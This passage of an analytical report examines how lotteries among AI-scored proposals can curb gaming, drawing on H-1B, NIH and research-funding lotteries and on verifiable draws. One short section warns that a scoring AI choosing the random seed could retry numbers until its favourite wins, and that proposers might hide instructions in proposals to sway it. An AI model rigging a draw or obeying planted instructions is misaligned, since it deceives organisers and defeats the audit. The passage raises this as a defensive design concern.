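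They can also leave the expensive checks until after the draw, as DHS does, and investigate only the winner. If the winner is a front, they disqualify it and the same entrant's other fronts, then draw again. Someone with five fronts in a pool of ten wins half the time, so the check would have to catch that person's winning fronts 80% of the time to cut the chance of winning to an honest entrant's 10%. Adding a penalty, such as a fine, would lower the detection rate needed.

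Another option is to require signatures from 50 residents for each proposal and let each resident sign only one. The 900 variants would then need 45,000 different signers. But a firm can pay people to collect signatures, while a small group with an unfamiliar idea may struggle to get 50.

### Caps on applications

AI can raise the number of entries even when nobody is trying to swamp a draw. The Research on Research Institute found a 57% rise in applications at 12 funders. The rise came as AI writing tools spread, although tighter research budgets could also have led people to apply more often.

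The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has seen mass entry. One scientist submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, most of which seemed to be at least partly AI-written. In 2025 NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project.

A limit of six applications per investigator may protect reviewers' time, but it is too loose for a lottery, since a proposer with six of the ten entries in a pool would win 60% of the time. A lottery needs a cap of one or two, although that stops an honest proposer with three good ideas from submitting them all. A cap per investigator also favours large laboratories, which can put a different colleague's name on each application. Capping the total number of entries would be worse, because a proposer with software could take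 every place in the first minute.

### Grouping similar proposals

Organisers can group similar proposals together so that they don't have to identify the proposers. They draw one group, with each group having an equal chance, and then choose a proposal from within it. If the 900 variants form one group and the 100 honest entries are all different, the variants together have about a 1% chance. In a threshold lottery, organisers can instead let each group take only one of the ten places. Grouping aims at what voting theorists call "independence of clones", which means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the chances of the others.

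The protection depends on how the organisers measure similarity. Software that compares wording will miss a plan that an AI has rewritten from scratch. Comparing the policies themselves, including the site, the budget and who gets paid, is safer because a proposer can't change those details without changing the policy. But small policy changes can be easy to make, such as ending a bus lane one stop earlier. If the 900 variants pass as 20 different groups, their combined chance rises to 17%.

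Honest proposals can also be nearly identical. Suppose 30 residents' groups independently ask for the same bus lane and the other 70 proposals are all different. The bus lane has a 30% chance in a plain draw but only 1.4% with grouping, which leaves each of the 30 groups with about a 0.05% chance of having its proposal drawn. The lower figure is defensible, since the city is choosing a policy and 30 requests don't make a bus lane 30 times better. But the requests are some evidence that people need the bus lane, and grouping discards that evidence because it treats independent requests the same as an organised campaign. It also gives honest groups a reason to make their plans look more unusual than they are.

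Organisers must decide which version in a group counts. If they draw one at random, a proposer can submit many versions to crowd out the honest ones in the group. If they take the highest-scoring version, everyone gets extra attempts at a high score. When several employers register the same H-1B worker, DHS uses the lowest wage level among the registrations, so an extra registration can lower the worker's chances but can't raise them. This works tolerably for visas because employers must certify, under penalty of perjury, that each job offer is real. In a policy contest, however, a rival could submit a bad version of someone's plan to lower the group's score. If proposers can't see one another's plans, using the earliest version avoids these problems, but it is unfair to a later proposer who had the same idea and worked it out better.

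### Fees and deposits

An entry fee makes mass entry expensive without any need to identify proposers or compare plans. But in a plain draw among 100 proposals, a proposer's first ticket is worth 1 unit and the second is worth 0.98, so a fee high enough to deter second entries deters nearly all first entries too. Organisers could make the first entry free and charge for the rest, but proposers could then use front groups to claim more free entries.

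A flat fee also deters people it isn't meant to deter. If adoption is worth £1 million to a developer, a fee of one unit is £10,000, which few residents' groups could pay. Waivers for small groups would help them, but front groups would also qualify because they are small groups on paper.

The H-1B entry fee rose from $10 to $215 before the 2025 draw and was still $215 in 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. Registrations fell by 126,000 in 2025. Fewer second registrations for the same worker can account for only about a fifth of that fall, and the rest came from a drop in the number of workers entered. The fee may have discouraged speculative entries, which would be useful, or it may have discouraged employers with little money. The totals don't show which, or how much of the fall the fee caused.

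Charging only the winner does less to stop copying. In the running example, a winner's fee of 50 units would halve the value of every ticket, but five tickets in a pool of ten would still be worth five times as much as one. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a winner's fee to raise revenue. Employers would pay $103,265 when they file the full application, after the draw.

Refunding the deposit whenever an entry passes the basic checks makes it easier on honest proposers. But someone whose copies pass also gets those deposits back, and loses only the use of the money for a few months. The organisers could keep the deposits of anyone caught submitting copies, but how well this deters copying depends on how well they can detect it.

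### Signs to watch for

Every remedy lets some copies or mass entries through, so organisers need to monitor the entries. The simplest measure is the average number per proposer, but it can hide a minority who submit many. In the 2023 H-1B draw, workers averaged 1.70 registrations each, but almost four in five had only one and the rest averaged 4.3. The proposers with the most entries are therefore the ones to examine first.

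Winners who don't follow through are another warning sign. DHS looks for employers that repeatedly win a place and then file no application, because that suggests they registered workers without a real job to offer. Similarly, a proposer who wins a hospital pilot but has no staff or plan for it may never have intended to run it.

Similarity between proposals is most informative inside the pool, where copies do the most damage. A popular idea will produce some honest near-duplicates, so organisers should compare the level of similarity in the pool with that among the top proposals from a round before the lottery. A sudden rise in plans with the same site, budget or contractor would be suspicious even if their wording differs.

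Shared funding is the best sign of front groups, and the hardest to see from the proposals. Organisers can ask the ten finalists who paid for the writing and who would be paid if the city adopted the plan, then compare addresses, officers and bank details. Some matches will be innocent, such as when ten unrelated clients hired the same consultancy, so organisers should ask about a match before excluding anyone.

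## Making the draw binding and open to checking

A lottery discourages gaming only if proposers believe that the organisers will keep to it after seeing the scores. But if the lottery has worked and nobody has gamed the scores, the highest-scoring proposal is probably the best one, which gives the organisers a good reason to choose it without a draw. In the running example with accurate scores, organisers who drop a draw among the top ten at the last minute and pick the top scorer raise the average quality of the chosen proposal from 1.7 to 2.5. Proposers who foresee this will write for the top score.

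### The temptation to take the top score

Braverman and Garg prove that this problem arises in their model of Jury and Contestant whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule. Jury can then always do even better by breaking its promise once people have responded.

The proof starts by supposing that Jury does not want to break its promise. When the rule leaves acceptance to chance at some score, Jury would do better to accept everyone who ends up there if most of them are qualified, counting those who gamed, and to reject them all if most are unqualified. Jury is therefore willing to leave the result to chance only where exactly half are qualified.

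At such a score, though, a lottery doesn't improve accuracy, because rejecting everyone would be right just as often. Jury could switch to a fixed rule that accepts people only at the scores where acceptance was already certain. Some people who used to settle for a chance of acceptance may now game their way up to those scores, but they are the better qualified members of that group, so accuracy doesn't fall. A lottery that Jury would willingly keep to is therefore never more accurate than the best fixed rule.

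Jury can be strongly tempted to ignore the draw once it sees the scores. In the earlier example with two possible scores, accepting half the low scorers stops all gaming and makes Jury right 75% of the time. Jury then knows that every low scorer is unqualified, so it could be right every time by rejecting them all. But if low scorers expect that, they all move up, because a guaranteed place is worth twice what they give up to move. Jury is then right only half the time.

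A city that runs its selector every year has some incentive to honour the draw, since proposers will remember a broken promise and the city will suffer for it in the next round. A city choosing a policy for a single vacant site lacks that incentive because it has no next round. Braverman and Garg add that the incentive is weaker when many organisations are choosing at once. If 20 cities use similar selectors and the same consultancies write for all of them, a city that quietly picks the top-scoring proposal barely changes what the consultancies write, and it gets a better policy.

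### Noisier information instead of a promise

Braverman and Garg instead propose giving the decision-maker less precise information. Suppose Jury sees a blurred version of each score, in which a low scorer looks like a high scorer half the time, and accepts everyone who looks high. Low scorers already have an even chance of being accepted, so moving up would not leave them better off, and nobody moves. Jury is again right 75% of the time, but now it has no reason to change its rule, because two-thirds of the people who look high are qualified and none of those who look low are.

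The fewer resources gaming takes, the more noise is needed to deter it. If scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ points, an extra point raises the chance of clearing a fixed bar by at most about 0.4/σ. When faking a point takes resources worth 0.02 of the value of acceptance, σ has to be at least 20 points, which is a lot on a 100-point scale.

Noise can also make the rule fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups, one of which can game the rule more easily. With a single bar and no noise, the most accurate bar suits the larger group and misjudges members of the smaller one more often. With enough noise, nobody in either group games the rule, and mistakes are equally common in both.

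They suggest restricting the kinds of information the decision-maker gets, because such a limit is easier to keep to than a promise to ignore what it already knows. For example, a city could collect traffic counts on five randomly chosen days instead of all year. Noise from the AI itself is less dependable. If a model's scores vary from one reading to the next, organisers can average 50 readings and remove most of the variation. To preserve it, they would have to promise to read each proposal only once, and they would have much the same reason to break that promise as to drop the lottery.

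### How a draw comes undone

Organisers can undo a lottery without openly dropping it, most simply by redrawing until they like the result. Someone who favours one of ten proposals and can order up to four redraws raises its chance of selection from 10% to 41%.

Redraws can also happen for respectable reasons. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, picks ten volunteers at random each year to serve on the committee that nominates its leaders. In August 2006 Andrew Lange, who ran the draw, cancelled the result after the people selected had begun preparing to serve. He explained in an announcement, forwarded by Farber (2006), that the list of volunteers had come out late and included one ineligible person, whom the draw had not picked.

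John Klensin (2006), in *Now there seems to be lack of communication here*, objected that a second draw is unbiased only if the decision to hold it comes before anyone has seen the first result. But the first result was also open to suspicion because, as the blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) pointed out, whoever compiled the late list could have biased the selection. The post also pointed out that a redraw set a precedent for discarding unwelcome results.

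Vetoes have a similar effect. In a pool of ten, each veto the organisers can use adds ten percentage points to the chance that their favoured proposal wins, so three vetoes raise it from 10% to 40%. If they veto every winner until the top scorer comes up, the result is the same as under the top-score rule.

It is harder to notice when organisers move the threshold after seeing the scores. Cutting the pool from ten to two raises the second-placed proposal's chance from 10% to 50%, and organisers can usually find a gap in the scores to justify the cut. The Swiss funder also uses the scores to set its pool, but it fixes the formula in advance.

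Letting losers re-enter weakens a lottery even when the organisers follow every rule. Suppose a proposer games a text into the pool once, then resubmits it every year for ten years, with a 10% chance in each draw. If the text keeps qualifying, it has about a 65% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a prize worth 100 units, the gaming is then worth up to 65 units, compared with 10 for a single draw, which restores most of the reward that the lottery removed.

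Banning re-entry would solve this, but it would also discard nine of the ten proposals in each pool because of bad luck. Allowing each policy three draws is a reasonable compromise, since it limits the policy's total chance of being drawn to 27%. Organisers could also change the scoring model between rounds, which helps if the old tricks don't work on the new model.

### A draw that anyone can repeat

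Organisers can expose most of this tampering by fixing everything else before the random numbers exist. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, set out a method that the IETF still uses. A policy selector could adapt it as follows:

1. Publish the rule, including the lottery line, the formula for picking a winner, and the source and date of the random numbers.
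2. Close submissions.
3. Score the proposals, number the ones in the pool, and publish a fingerprint of the scored list.
4. Wait for the public source to produce its random numbers, which must not have existed when submissions closed or when the fingerprint came out.
5. Compute the winner.
6. Release the list and the computation, and give people a week or so to repeat it and complain.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one score changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash. Organisers can therefore keep the scores private until after the draw and still prove that they didn't alter them. They should add a long random string to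 the file and reveal the string later, so that nobody can work out the file's contents by hashing guesses.

For election audits, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties to hash their ballot-record files and upload them by a deadline. Officials also hold a public meeting to generate the random number that determines which ballots to inspect. In 2025 they rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate it, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

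The IETF takes its random numbers from public lotteries. In *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (IETF, 2026), the chair confirmed that the final list had been published and named four upcoming lottery draws, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Australia. Mishra (2026) reported in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* that nobody challenged the result. Eastlake advises against using stock prices, because a merger or a trading suspension can leave doubt about which number counts.

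A randomness beacon is a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The US standards agency NIST runs one that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes it as a prototype. NIST signs and time-stamps each value and includes a hash of the one before, so it can't change an old value without someone noticing. Users still have to trust NIST not to choose a value or leak it early. With drand, another beacon, a group of organisations around the world produces each value jointly, so no single member can predict or bias it. Organisers can also combine several beacons, which protects the draw if someone tampers with one.

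To pick one of ten proposals, a computer hashes the random numbers, treats the result as a large whole number and divides it by ten. The remainder plus one is the winner's position on the list. For a weighted lottery, the computer converts the hash into a fraction between 0 and 1 and uses that as the random point on the line of chances.

### Withdrawals and replacements

Removing an entry from the list can change who wins, which gives proposers another way to cheat. Rescorla (2023), in *On 3797 alternatives*, describes ten allied volunteers who all enter, wait until they can compute the result, and then choose among 1,024 combinations of withdrawals to get the committee they want. In a policy contest, if each version of the list gives an unrelated result, someone with three of the ten places in a pool could use this method to raise their chance of winning from 30% to about 78%.

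Eastlake's solution is to freeze the numbered list. If the draw picks an ineligible entry, the organisers skip it and compute the next pick from the same random numbers. The timing of the draw matters too. According to *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the IETF moved all its lottery draws in 2025 to after the period for disputing the list, so nobody could dispute a name knowing how its removal would change the result.

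Thomson (2023), in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, proposes a different formula, which computes a separate number for each entry from its label and the random key. The entry with the lowest number wins. Each number is computed separately, so removing one entry doesn't change the order of the others.

But if everyone can see which proposer is next in line, that proposer can pay the winner to withdraw. Eastlake (2024), in a revised draft of the IETF method, discusses a similar worry, that people might decline a seat to pass it to a known successor. The draft allows the remaining names to be reshuffled when someone declines. A policy selector could do the same when a winner withdraws voluntarily, and use the original order only when a winner is disqualified.

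### Keeping the scoring AI away from the random numbers

The AI that scores the proposals must not also supply the random numbers. If it chose the number that starts the computation, it could try different numbers until its top-scoring proposal won, which would take about ten tries in a pool of ten. Anyone who repeated the computation would find nothing wrong. A proposer might also hide instructions in a proposal that influence both its score and the AI's choice of number.

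People have abused this kind of access. Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran the Hot Lotto lottery in the United States, rigged its draws, according to the business news site Verdict.

If organisers don't trust any outside source, participants can produce the random number together. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which each participant picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it before anyone reveals theirs. One honest participant is enough to keep the others from planning the result. But the last person to reveal can work out who will win and may refuse to reveal their number, so the rules need to penalise anyone who does this.

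### A fair draw among unfair scores

Repeating the computation can prove that the draw was fair, but not that the scores were. If the selector overrates padded proposals, a fair draw will still be choosing among padded proposals. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), which applies similar methods to the US diversity visa lottery, uses the term "procedural regularity" for decisions that consistently follow an announced rule. It treats proof of procedural regularity as a basis for investigating the separate questions of whether a system discriminates or breaks the law.

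Scores are harder to check than draws. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that anyone can rerun a rule if it is public, uses no chance and has known inputs. But if organisers publish the scoring model before the deadline, a consultancy can test its drafts on it. The organisers could instead publish a hash of the model and its instructions, and let an independent auditor rerun the scoring afterwards. Proposers would know that nobody had swapped the model after reading their plans, and the hash would not help them game it.

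### Equal treatment, reasons and vetoes

Public bodies may have a legal duty to treat like cases alike. Braverman and Garg note that the law in some places forbids the use of chance in college admissions. Noisier information might satisfy such a law more easily than a lottery, since two applicants who look the same to the decision-maker get the same result. But when there is only one place to fill, two identical proposals can't both win, so the most a city can offer them is equal odds.

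*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues that randomness can make algorithmic decisions fairer. When many decision-makers use the same model and always follow its top choice, they can all turn down the same people. The argument also applies to a policy selector if many cities buy the same one, because without a lottery, a good plan that the model underrates would have no chance in any of them.

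If the city has a duty to give reasons, it can easily do so for proposals outside the pool by naming the check they failed or the score they needed. For a proposal that lost the draw, the only honest reason is the random number. Whether that is enough depends on the country and on the law that gives the city its power to decide. The city is legally safer if a formal rule provides for the lottery, as DHS's regulations do for H-1B visas.

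The law may also require officials to keep the final say, and a city must be able to refuse a plan that turns out to be illegal or dangerous. It can limit this veto by listing the grounds in the published rule, such as a breach of law, a false statement or a cost above the budget. Officials should check the whole pool against that list before the draw, when they don't know which proposal will win. Afterwards, they should refuse the winner only if new evidence shows that one of the listed grounds applies. Eastlake's 2024 draft recommends announcing who has been removed and why, which would let proposers see whether officials apply the grounds evenly.

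Where the law allows, a council that has to approve the final policy could vote before the draw to accept whichever of the ten is drawn. Councillors who object to one of them would then have to give their reasons while it still had only a 10% chance of winning.

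## Judging from real lotteries whether applicants game less

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants by lottery since 2013, and several European funders now do something similar. Their records are the best available evidence on whether people write differently when chance decides part of the outcome. The H-1B visa lottery showed that people stop submitting duplicates once duplicates no longer help, but registering a worker involves almost no writing, so it is weak evidence about how applicants write.

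### What less gaming would look like

If a lottery reduces gaming, proposers should spend less time preparing their proposals, because there is less to gain. Preparation time is fairly easy to measure but hard to interpret. A proposer who saves two days may have left out padding or skipped useful evidence, such as traffic figures. Preparation time also becomes a poor measure of gaming once AI can reword a proposal in minutes.

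Scores should also predict quality better, since fewer high scores would come from gaming. To check this, organisers need to know how proposals with a range of scores turned out, both before and after the lottery was introduced. The draw provides that information for the later period, but organisers probably adopted only the top scorers before then.

Another sign of gaming is a cluster of proposals just above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 70 and proposers can roughly predict their scores, many will aim for 71 and few will score 69. A lottery that reduces gaming should shrink this cluster. The test works only with a published pass mark, since nobody can aim precisely at a line that depends on everyone else's scores. Reviewers can also create a cluster by rounding up proposals they like.

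### Ten days' work in New Zealand

New Zealand's Health Research Council awards Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000 for untested ideas. Applicants submit six anonymous pages. Three panel members each vote on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field, and two yes votes put it in the draw. From 2013 to 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panel screened out 308, and 56 of the other 86 won funding.

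Yearly figures in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) show that the draw usually decided very little. Only three of the 17 applications in the first draw won, but from 2014 to 2019, 53 of 69 (77%) did. In 2016 and 2018, every application that passed the panel got a grant. Over those six years, passing the panel was therefore worth almost as much as in an ordinary contest.

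Liu and colleagues invited 325 applicants to take a survey, and 126 answered. Three-quarters said the possibility of a draw made no difference to the time they spent applying, while 16% said they spent less and 5% said they spent more. The median estimate of time spent was ten days. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts that a 77% chance of winning the draw would cut effort by about a quarter, compared with funding everyone who passes. The reported saving is smaller, averaging at most 16% even if everyone who spent less had spent no time at all. Liu and colleagues say effort changed little because applicants still had to persuade the panel, and add that people who lose the draw may save time later by resubmitting the same text.

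A quarter of respondents, 31 people, said the draw affected how they approached or wrote the application. One, quoted in the paper, concentrated on showing that the project met the "transformative" criterion, knowing that the panel would not rank the proposals. A threshold lottery should have this effect, but the survey doesn't show whether the applicant was explaining a bold idea more clearly or making an ordinary idea sound bold.

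The survey probably overstates how much applicants liked the lottery. Of those who replied, 63% accepted it for these grants and 40% for other kinds. But among applicants from the 2013 to 2018 rounds, winners were much more favourable and also more likely to reply (61%, compared with 24% of those the panel had rejected). Some respondents were recalling applications from five years earlier. The council sent the survey, and 50 people answered while waiting for its decision on their applications. Although the survey was anonymous, they had little reason to admit to padding.

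A smaller trial at the University of Leeds suggests that lotteries can change reviewers' behaviour too. Six proposals there went into a draw for one remaining grant. Davies and Ingram report in *Sceptics and champions* that seven of the 12 applicants who responded said the lottery did not influence their decision to apply, and three found it off-putting. One reviewer noticed that passing more proposals would lower each one's chance in the draw. If reviewers become stricter for this reason, scores will change even if applicants write as before.

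### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

In lottery-first selection, people enter a draw with a short statement, and only those drawn write a full proposal, which reviewers then judge in the usual way. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education has used this method since 2023 for Freiraum, a programme that funds new ideas in university teaching. Denmark's Villum Foundation uses a very similar method.

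Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. The hours in the table are averages from their surveys.

| Stage | Number | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement, up to 1,500 characters | 6,033 | 10.7 (applicant 6.1, collaborators 4.6) |
| Drawn by lot | 500 | |
| Full proposal, up to 9,000 characters | 461 | 72 (applicant 39, collaborators 33) |
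| Review by an academic | two per proposal | 1.9 |
| Funded | 152 | |

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.19 million in working time and fees, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have cost if everyone had gone straight to a full proposal. The round had €50 million to award, so the conventional process would have cost about a quarter of that.

The €13.13 million comes from a simulation. For each of the 6,033 applicants, the researchers drew one respondent's survey answer about how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without a lottery, and used it as the probability that the applicant would write one. They then assigned each simulated writer hours from the answers of people who had written full proposals in the real round, and valued each hour at €40.

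This method probably overstates the saving. The people who reported those hours had already won the draw and had about a one-in-three chance of funding. In a conventional round, their chance would have been around 4%, and they might well have put in less work. Only 16% of applicants answered the first survey, and 82 people answered the one about full proposals. There was also no control group. Before the lottery, the foundation took proposals first come, first served until it had 600, so it never ran the conventional process in the simulation.

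Applicants and their collaborators spent nearly 11 hours on each short statement, even though the quality of the writing didn't affect an eligible statement's chance in the draw. At €40 an hour, that comes to about €2.6 million in total, more than half the cost of the lottery-first process. Some of this time went into planning the project, which the full proposal would have needed anyway. Even so, organisers shouldn't assume that people will stop polishing a text as soon as its quality no longer affects their chances.

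Entering several statements could still improve someone's odds. The foundation excluded identical or very similar statements from the same working group, and its eligibility checks removed 241 entries in all.

Lottery-first selection doesn't make the later contest less worth gaming. Suppose the selector in the running example draws ten of the 100 proposers, lets them write proposals, and adopts the highest-scoring one. If one finalist gains a quarter of a point by rewording and nobody else does, that finalist's chance rises from 10% to between 25% and 34%. That increase is worth 15 to 24 units, compared with 4 to 7 when all 100 compete. Each finalist therefore has a stronger reason to reword, but if all ten do so at half a unit each, they spend 5 units in total, compared with 50 if all 100 competed and reworded.

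If ten names were drawn before scoring and the scores were accurate, the winner's quality would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, slightly below the 1.7 from a draw among the ten top scorers. Drawing first does better if many people can game the scores. If ten proposers with average policies all know a trick that guarantees a top score, a draw among the top ten always adopts an average policy. Drawing ten names before scoring excludes all ten of these proposers a third of the time, which raises the expected quality to 0.5 standard deviations above the mean.

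Luebber and colleagues couldn't compare the quality of the proposals, because they weren't allowed to read them. Reviewers said the quality was about what they had expected. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether the proposals contained less padding than they would have without a lottery.

### More applicants in Britain

The British Academy has drawn lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, since 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and about 60% pass. The British Academy (2025) reported 1,200 applications and 212 awards for the 2025 round. If the usual share passed, each application in the draw had roughly a 29% chance, so the lottery reduced the value of passing much more than New Zealand's did.

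The clearest change is that more people apply. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports a rise of about 70%, from around 600 per round to more than 1,100. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, since RoRI found that applications were rising generally.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, allow for such trends by comparing the grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, which had no lottery. Using difference-in-differences, they subtract the change in the fellowships from the change in the grants, and find about 500 additional applicants a year. This is fairly good evidence that the lottery attracted people, though AI may have increased applications for small grants more than for fellowships.

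More applicants can cancel out the effort a lottery saves. With 1,100 applicants instead of 600, the total time spent falls only if each person spends less than 55% as long as before. The Academy hoped the new process would take applicants less time, but its published results cover who applies and who wins, not how long applying takes. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see what the research produces.

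Applications did not rise at the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which since 2023 has drawn lots among proposals just below its top tier. NERC (2025) counted about 605 applications in the four rounds before the change and the same number in the four after. The council already limited the number of applications, so a lottery had little room to attract more. Its evaluation focused on bias against groups of applicants and found small effects, mostly consistent with chance. When the analysts simulated a draw among all fundable proposals, the gaps between groups hardly narrowed, because most of the difference arose when reviewers scored the proposals. A draw would also leave the effects of gaming at that stage in place.

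The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how to fund research better, ran simulations and trials of partial randomisation, in which funders draw lots among fundable proposals near the budget cutoff. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, the unit concluded that the evidence was too weak to call this a highly effective tool. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, notes that funders still have to do all the work of finding the cutoff. Applicants also still have to reach it, so a draw this narrow gives most of them little reason to write differently. The unit's conclusion is therefore weaker evidence about wide draws.

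### Whether the judges could pick winners

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used a jury and a lottery side by side, which gives some evidence about how well judges predict quality. The foundation says it introduced the method in 2017 for a programme called "Experiment!". In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the eligible applications, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew more winners.

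In *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) report that projects chosen by the jury and projects chosen by lottery did not differ on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. If the jury couldn't tell which eligible projects would do best, drawing lots among them did little harm. But the numbers in each round were small, and bold projects can be worthwhile without producing many papers. The comparison also can't show whether the lottery reduced gaming, because that would require knowing whether the jury's judgements became more accurate after the lottery was introduced.

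### Poor methods that spread by imitation

Publication counts are a particularly doubtful measure because careless research can produce more papers. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulated how this could lower standards across a field and whether a lottery would stop it. Poor methods spread in their model because successful labs train the next generation, without anyone deliberately gaming anything.

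The simulation has 100 labs, each with its own false positive rate, the chance that it finds an effect that isn't there. All start at 5%. One hypothesis in ten is true, and a lab that tests a true one detects the effect 80% of the time. In the basic version, labs can publish only positive results, so a lab with a higher false positive rate publishes more. At each step the model does the following:

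1. Every lab with money runs a study, which costs one unit of funding, and publishes if the result is positive.
2. The oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. A new lab replaces it and copies, with small random changes, the methods of whichever lab in another random ten has published most.
3. Ten random labs apply for a grant, and the funder picks one.

Smaldino and colleagues compared three ways for a funder to choose a lab. When the funder chose the lab with the most publications, false positive rates climbed steeply. When it chose at random, they rose more slowly but ended up just as high. When it chose the lab with the lowest false positive rate, standards stayed high as long as grants were small.

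The lottery failed in the long run because new labs still copied the most published ones, and random funding didn't counteract that. Results improved when the funder added a quality screen, excluding labs whose false positive rate was above a limit and drawing lots among the rest. Compared with a pure lottery, even a lenient limit of 30% often cut the share of published findings that were false by 60%. When grants were very large, the screen had to be combined with better peer review and the publication of negative results.

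Proposers could spread gaming in the same way by imitating past winners. If padded plans win more often, the next round will contain more padding, even from people who think they are learning how to write a good proposal. A draw would slow this, but the simulation suggests that the screen matters more in the long run. The simulation also makes screening look easier than it is, because its funder knows every lab's true false positive rate. Smaldino and colleagues warn that people can game automated assessments of rigour, so a city would benefit only if its screen were hard to game.

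### From many small grants to one large policy

Research funders usually make many awards, so their draws leave people who qualify with better odds than a policy selector with one place would.

| Draw | Chance of winning after qualifying | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–19 | 65% | NZ$150,000 |
| British Academy, 2025 | about 29% | up to £10,000 |
| Leeds | 17% | up to £50,000 |
| Running example, top ten | 10% | adoption of one policy |

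The lower odds should make a policy lottery better at discouraging gaming than these trials suggest, since qualifying is worth only a tenth of the prize. But larger prizes increase the incentive to game. If adoption is worth £1 million to a developer, a 10% chance is worth £100,000, ten times the largest British Academy grant. A developer who wants the city's only vacant site also has just one chance, whereas a researcher who loses can usually try another funder or wait a year.

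People also have different reasons for making an effort. One New Zealand applicant said the draw made no difference because they always tried to do their best, however unlikely they were to succeed. A consultancy working for a fee would probably respond more to the odds. A lottery might therefore do more to discourage gaming by the consultancy than by these researchers, but it might also discourage the consultancy's honest work.

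Most of these applicants were also writing for human reviewers. Gaming an AI selector may take so little effort that a lottery that discourages applicants from spending ten days on an application would not stop them from spending ten minutes rewording it. The real lotteries provide almost no evidence about that case.

### An experiment that would settle more

Trials of funding lotteries usually test whether the draw picks good projects, which takes a long time. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, work through an example with a large British health funder. To detect a moderate difference in benefit to patients, a trial would need 264 funded projects. With a success rate of 20%, that means 1,320 applications, which would take the funder more than seven years to collect. Final results would come about ten years later.

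In that design, organisers assign applications to the draw or the panel after people have written them. Applicants don't know which they will face, so the trial can't show whether a lottery changes what they write. Stafford and colleagues also discuss "shadow experiments", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and simulates what a draw would have done. These are much cheaper but have the same limitation. To measure gaming, organisers have to assign people to a rule at random and tell them which one they face before they write.

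A city with six equal budgets for neighbourhood projects and 600 proposers could test whether a lottery reduces gaming. It would randomly split the proposers into six contests of 100, with one budget for the winner of each. Two contests would choose the top scorer, two would draw the winner from the top ten, and two would draw from the top 75. All six would use the same AI and criteria. Everyone would start with the same 1% chance, so no group would have much cause to complain.

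Each proposer would submit a first draft, then learn the rule and have a week to revise. The AI would score both versions. Staff would reduce each version to a plain summary of the policy, its cost and its evidence, and experts who didn't know the rule or the score would judge the summaries. If the AI's score rose while the experts' judgement stayed the same, the proposer would have changed only the presentation. To separate gaming from clearer writing, two people could independently count the claims in each version that the plan doesn't support.

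This experiment could test the payoff formula. At half a unit for a quarter-point gain, the earlier calculations imply that rewording is still worthwhile in a draw among the top ten but not in a draw among the top 75. If unsupported claims fell only in the wider draw, proposers would be responding to the odds roughly as the formula predicts. If they fell equally in both, the mere mention of a lottery might have discouraged people. If they fell in neither, organisers would have good reason to doubt that a lottery deters low-effort gaming.

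Every proposal would provide data, whether or not it won, so 200 proposers under each rule would be enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in how much people gamed. But the organisers could reliably detect only a large difference in how well scores predicted quality, such as a correlation of 0.5 under one rule and 0.2 under another.

The organisers would have to keep the groups apart. A consultancy with clients under two rules might write the same way for both, so all its clients should face the same rule. The city should also meet the standard that *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) sets for RoRI's work with funders, which includes choosing the main measure in advance and publishing the results whatever they are.

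One round would probably understate the gaming, because proposers would not yet know what the AI rewards. The city could run three rounds with the same people under the same rules and publish the winning proposals after each. By the third round, proposers would have had time to learn from the winners, so the difference between the rules would better indicate how a permanent selector would fare.
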